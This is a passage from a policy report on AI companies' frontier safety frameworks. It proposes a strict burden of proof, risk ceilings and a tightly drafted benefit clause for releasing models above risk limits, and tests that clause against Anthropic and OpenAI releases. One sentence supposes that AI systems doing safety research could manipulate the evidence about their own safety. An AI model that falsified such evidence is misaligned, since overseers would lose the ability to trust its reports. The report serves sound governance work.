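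A lack of proven harm does not prove that a model is safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier version of Google's framework let the company adjust its security for models similar to widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under that wording, the absence of proven harm counted in favour of weaker protection.

### Setting the limit in advance

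One partial remedy from research on risk acceptance is to set the limit before anyone knows which model it will stop, which makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues made an early case for basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be.

But a fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Because these estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. That is reasonable, but it leaves the burden of proof unclear, since a company could exceed the limit and still go ahead.

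Copying a limit from another industry doesn't avoid the value judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths, but one in a billion for an accident with 1,000. The limit for the larger accident is 10,000 times lower, although keeping expected deaths equal would require it to be only 100 times lower.

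In many industries, companies must also keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This rule favors safety, since it might require a company to spend 5 billion dollars to avoid 3 billion in expected harm, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would not.

Later research found much weaker rules in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 25% on proof that its deployment safeguards would be sufficient, because the company left that judgement to an internal governance body instead of making the case in advance. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out safety margins. They contrast this with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

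### Objections to a strict burden

People can also die because a model is held back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects great benefits from AI in medicine, science and poverty reduction. In the example, if the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, refusing the release loses a net 19 billion dollars. If the chance is 1%, allowing it loses a net 80 billion. Wrongly releasing the model is the bigger mistake, so it is reasonable for the developer to bear the burden of proof. But if the benefit were 60 billion dollars, wrongly refusing would lose 59 billion and wrongly releasing 40 billion, so the same reasoning would favour release.

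A strict burden does not have to rule out every release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices change the risk. Suppose releasing the model only to vetted users would preserve 15 billion dollars of the benefit and cut the chance of catastrophe to a tenth. Expected harm would then be at most 10 billion dollars, so the developer could meet even the strict burden. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that requiring developers to demonstrate safety could encourage phased releases.

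A strict burden of proof can favour less careful developers and even penalise honesty. A developer that studies the risk thoroughly and reports a range up to 1% has to wait, while one that barely looks and reports 0.05% goes ahead. This is a serious problem for a company that adopts a strict burden alone, but it is a reason to apply the same burden to every developer rather than to weaken it. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

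Developers can respond to the hardest objection, that nobody can prove a negative, by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers do not have to show that the risk is zero. They may argue, for example, that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, which testers can check.

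Even that may be too much to ask for the most capable models. A developer that relied only on its record would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance per release was below 0.1%. Developers therefore have to argue from an understanding of how the harm could happen. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases become less useful when risks are numerous or hard to model. Safety cases also cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

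For some models, a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban until the science improves, and its supporters should say so. The burden may also become harder to meet as AI does more of the safety research. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because the AI systems that produced much of the evidence could have manipulated it.

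## Drafting that limits abuse

The simplest benefit clause would let a company release a model above its risk limit "if the benefits justify the risk". A company could use that wording to defend almost any release. Nine additions would make the clause much harder to abuse. Most of them already exist in safety regulation, technical standards or proposals for AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also suggests that developers could improve a lot by copying each other. It found that a developer that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 75% on risk governance, while the median developer scored 20%.

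### A ceiling on risk and a minimum set of safeguards

Without an upper limit on risk, a company can justify any risk by claiming a large enough benefit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets such a limit, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls any risk above it unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". For a major industrial site, HSE proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. If the invented 0.1% cap from the first section covered one year, it would allow five times that probability for a disaster that kills 20,000 times as many people.

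An AI developer should cap a model's total risk, so that the company can't subtract the danger rivals already pose or judge each risk separately. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the cap can be based on what the model is able to do instead. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release can't change the baseline.

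A company that signed the Seoul commitments could use its threshold for intolerable risk as the ceiling and set its ordinary limit lower. The benefit clause would then apply only to risks between the two.

A ceiling will sometimes block a release that would do more good than harm. HSE notes criticism that fixed limits encourage decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and it allows an activity above its limit for "exceptional reasons". An AI company that copied this exception and judged the reasons itself would remove most of the ceiling's value.

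The clause should also keep a minimum set of safeguards in force, because a company could otherwise cite benefits to remove protections that are expensive or annoy customers. The HSE guide *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous sites, treats established good practice as the minimum. Under this guidance, companies should relax controls only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought. Anthropic already promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

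A fixed list of safeguards can become outdated, so the company should be able to replace one with another that performs at least as well in tests. Until it has one, legitimate users have to put up with any filter on the list that blocks too much.

### Benefits that count, and narrower releases

If a company can count its revenue or its good influence on the industry as benefits, it can use them to justify every release. Makers of medical devices must use a narrower definition. Bills (2021), who helped write the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, explains in *ISO 14971:2019* that the standard defines a benefit as a good effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health. A manufacturer can use such benefits to justify an unacceptable risk only after it has applied all possible risk controls.

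Bills gives the example of an early mechanical heart. American regulators allowed it even though about 40% of patients died with it, because 70% died without it. No regulator would accept a 40% risk of death for the general public, but these patients chose the risk and stood to gain from it. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen the risk, so an AI clause needs a ceiling on risk as well as a narrow definition of benefits.

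The clause could count only specific benefits that the release would bring to identified people outside the company. It should expressly exclude revenue, market position and the company's general mission. This would rule out Anthropic's best argument, that its safety practices spread to other developers, and it would disadvantage general-purpose models whose best uses nobody can predict. HSE uses a broader framework and accepts that people tolerate risks for the sake of jobs or cheaper production. But a company can consider those wider benefits when it sets its ordinary limit, and it shouldn't count them again to justify an exception.

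The company should also have to show that no delay, extra safeguard or more restricted release would provide most of the benefits at lower risk. Otherwise it can compare a full release with no release at all, as if those were the only options.

The drafter has to decide how much benefit the company must give up for a safer option. When a risk is close to the tolerable limit, HSE expects a company to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is at least ten times its benefit. In the previous section's example, releasing the model only to vetted users would keep $15 billion of its $20 billion in benefits and cut the chance of catastrophe to a tenth.

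The most optimistic estimate puts the expected harm of a wide release at $1 billion. On that estimate, this restriction gives up $5 billion in benefits to avoid $0.9 billion in harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would favour the wide release. Under the tenfold test, the company would have to choose the restricted release, because the benefits lost are less than six times the harm avoided.

If the optimistic estimate is right, the restriction costs society $4.1 billion overall. HSE's test mainly compares a company's costs with other people's safety, but here the public also loses benefits, so a drafter could reasonably choose a factor lower than ten.

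### Outside confirmation and a disinterested decision

A company that cites an emergency, an urgent need or a rival's conduct as justification shouldn't be the only judge of whether the claim is true. The clause can name an outside body that must confirm the claim in writing. For example, a national cybersecurity agency could confirm that attackers will probably have a similar model soon, so defenders need this one now.

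METR's original escape clause, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly limited abuse. Before using it, a developer had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer also had to inform state authorities, but did not need their agreement.

If a clause requires an outside body's agreement, an agency may respond slowly or lack the necessary expertise, and a government may have its own reasons for wanting the model released. It's therefore better for the outside body only to confirm the facts and for someone else to make the decision.

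People who profit from a launch shouldn't decide whether its benefits justify its risks. METR's example safety framework gives oversight to a board-level committee or another independent body. Internal and external teams review the proposed decision with at least as much information as the people who tested the model, and the committee can demand more tests or safeguards before it decides. The executive who monitors risk cannot also be responsible for research or products. Williams and Freund's proposal for board approval would similarly limit executives' power.

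Directors who are independent of the chief executive may still own shares in the company. A stricter clause would require a panel whose members have no financial stake in the release. Such a panel may know less about the technology. It may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster but probably not for delaying a medicine by a year.

METR's example framework has no benefit exception, so a company following it does not proceed while a risk is unacceptable. But METR wrote it mainly to show how a company could meet EU and California requirements, and does not recommend it where no law requires it.

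### Reasons, expiry and amendments

The clause should require a company to publish its reasons for a release, including its estimate of the benefits, before the release happens. If the company explains itself only afterwards, it can adjust its reasons to fit what happened. Publishing two weeks ahead would give outsiders some time to find mistakes, although it would also delay the benefits and alert competitors.

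Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that having to explain decisions affects how people make them. After the company published a report on its safeguards in 2025, colleagues discussing changes to its filters often pointed out that they would have to explain those changes in the next update. Karnofsky worked on that report and favours this kind of transparency, but he saw these decisions firsthand.

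The permission should also expire, since the facts that justified it may change. In less than a year, a competitor released a mechanical heart with a 30% death rate, and the first manufacturer had to withdraw its own device until it could match the safer one. An AI company that had to renew its permission every six months would likewise lose it if a safer model could provide the same benefits. This reverses the effect of a competitor clause, because a rival's progress on safety would make the rule stricter.

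An expiry date only works if the company can withdraw the model, so the clause shouldn't cover published weights, which can't be recalled. Google DeepMind's benefit clause, however, is meant for published weights. Withdrawal also hurts customers who have come to depend on the model, and a panel may renew the permission just to spare them.

A company could avoid all these limits by amending the clause just before it would block a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification and that outsiders struggle to judge such changes without a change log. METR's example framework requires a change log that gives reasons, and approval from the people who oversee risk. But those people could still approve a looser rule for a model that the company is already testing.

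A stricter clause would apply looser rules only to future models. It would also have to define a new model, or the company could make a few changes to an existing one and claim that the looser rules apply. METR follows EU guidelines that treat everything a company develops from the same pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training, as one model, so the start of that run is a good cutoff. With this cutoff, the company couldn't correct an overly strict rule for a model already in training. But even Karnofsky, who defends flexible policies, thinks that changing a policy at the "last possible moment" could encourage a race to the bottom much more than an earlier, principled revision.

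### The clause in full

This clause combines the nine limits. It is this report's own illustration, and no company uses it.

> The company may release a model above its ordinary risk limit only if it proves that (a) total risk stays below [ceiling], which no benefit can override; (b) this release would bring specific benefits to identified people outside the company, not counting revenue, market position or the company's mission; and (c) no delay, safeguard or narrower release would secure most of those benefits at lower risk. [Named outside body] must first confirm the need in writing. A panel whose members have no financial stake in the release then decides, and it refuses if serious doubt remains. The company publishes its reasons 14 days before release and gives any hazardous details to the panel instead. Permission lasts six months and covers only access that the company can withdraw.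 Renewal requires fresh proof. The safeguards in Annex A stay in force throughout. No loosening of this clause or its limits applies to a model whose pre-training has begun.

### How it would have worked in three earlier cases

Anthropic would probably still have released Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the model's risks as low or very low, so it could have argued that the model was below any sensible ordinary limit and needed no exception. But Anthropic would have had to set such a limit, which its current policy doesn't do.

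Under stricter drafting, most of the benefits cited in Anthropic's two Risk Reports would not have counted for a model above the limit, including the company's influence on other companies and its support for legislation. Scientists' work with Claude could have counted if Anthropic had shown what the new model let them do that an older one did not. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could not have approved the release by themselves. When Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, it would have had to apply both the old and new thresholds to models already in training.

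The clause would not have revealed that the filters on contractors' platforms were off, so a panel would have relied on the same false assumption as Anthropic.

OpenAI has not publicly used its competitor clause, so replacing it would not have changed any known release. But in future, a rival's carelessness would no longer be enough to justify lowering safeguards. OpenAI would have to identify people who would benefit, such as security researchers whose work its filters interrupt, and explain why it couldn't give them vetted access instead.

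A fixed minimum would also limit how far safeguards could fall. In the earlier example, five careful developers lowered their safeguards from level 90 to 61, and successful attacks rose by 58%. If the minimum had been 85, successful attacks would have risen by 10%, from 25 to 27.5.

OpenAI could still avoid needing the exception by counting rivals' models in its ordinary release decisions. To prevent this, its policy would need a fixed baseline for the ordinary limit too, like the one in its biological threshold.

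Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview would not have fallen under the clause, because the company's policy had no limit for cyberattacks. If the policy had included one, the April release would probably have qualified, provided an outside body confirmed the need. The benefits were specific, and the partners maintained much of the software at risk, though the two-week notice would have delayed their work. The expansion in early June would probably have qualified too, because many of the new partners had private code that only they could repair.

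The public release of Fable 5 could not have qualified as a defensive measure, because the restricted programme already provided most of the defensive benefit. Anthropic could still have argued that the new filters brought the risk below the ordinary limit. The decision would then have depended on how well the filters worked, which can't be determined by applying a benefit clause.

The original permission would have expired in early October. To renew it, Anthropic would have had to present new evidence, including how many of the reported flaws maintainers had fixed.

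### Objections, and what only law can do

Karnofsky objects to rigid commitments mainly because companies can't predict the future well enough to write good ones. Employees who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. A company that adopted the rule only to look good will probably abandon it when it becomes expensive. He therefore prefers targets that are "ambitious but achievable".

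Most of the nine limits would meet that test. A company can publish its reasons or set an expiry date without a scientific breakthrough. His objection applies more strongly to the ceiling, because a company may one day have a very profitable model that nobody knows how to make safe enough. A law would make the ceiling harder to change, but lawmakers also respond to pressure, as New York's legislature did when it removed its ban on unreasonable risk.

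Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Ziosi and colleagues report that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can evaluate advanced models rigorously. Developers often choose and pay their reviewers, set the scope of the work, and may be able to veto publication of the results. Ziosi and colleagues collect proposals that include pooled funding, a regulator that keeps a list of reviewers and assigns them in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

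Companies could voluntarily pay into a common fund and give reviewers a contractual right to publish. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could encourage new review organisations by committing to work with them. But only a law can require every developer to accept a reviewer it didn't choose. Training enough experts would still take years, so the ordinary limit shouldn't be so strict that every release needs an exception.

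Publishing the reasons for a release could help attackers, for instance by revealing which safeguards are weak. METR's example framework therefore allows redactions for a few purposes, such as public safety and trade secrets. The company has to justify each redaction, keep the full text for five years and show it to an independent expert. Companies can do this without a new law. The estimate of benefits should rarely need redacting, since an attacker learns little from the number of patients a model might help. A company could still call the estimate a trade secret, so the expert should be able to challenge that claim.

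The most serious problem is that a company can delete a voluntary clause, including the part that restricts amendments. A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* posted on the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". METR already expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient when it introduced the idea of these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

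A company could bind itself a little more firmly by putting the clause in the framework it publishes under California's Senate Bill 53, although it could still amend that framework on its own. Only a law can prevent a developer from loosening the clause for a model already in training, apply the same limits to its competitors, and give the panel a veto the company can't revoke.

Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies". He has also found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice is feasible, and that it is much easier to require something developers already do. A company that adopted such a clause voluntarily could make it easier to pass a law that binds everyone.
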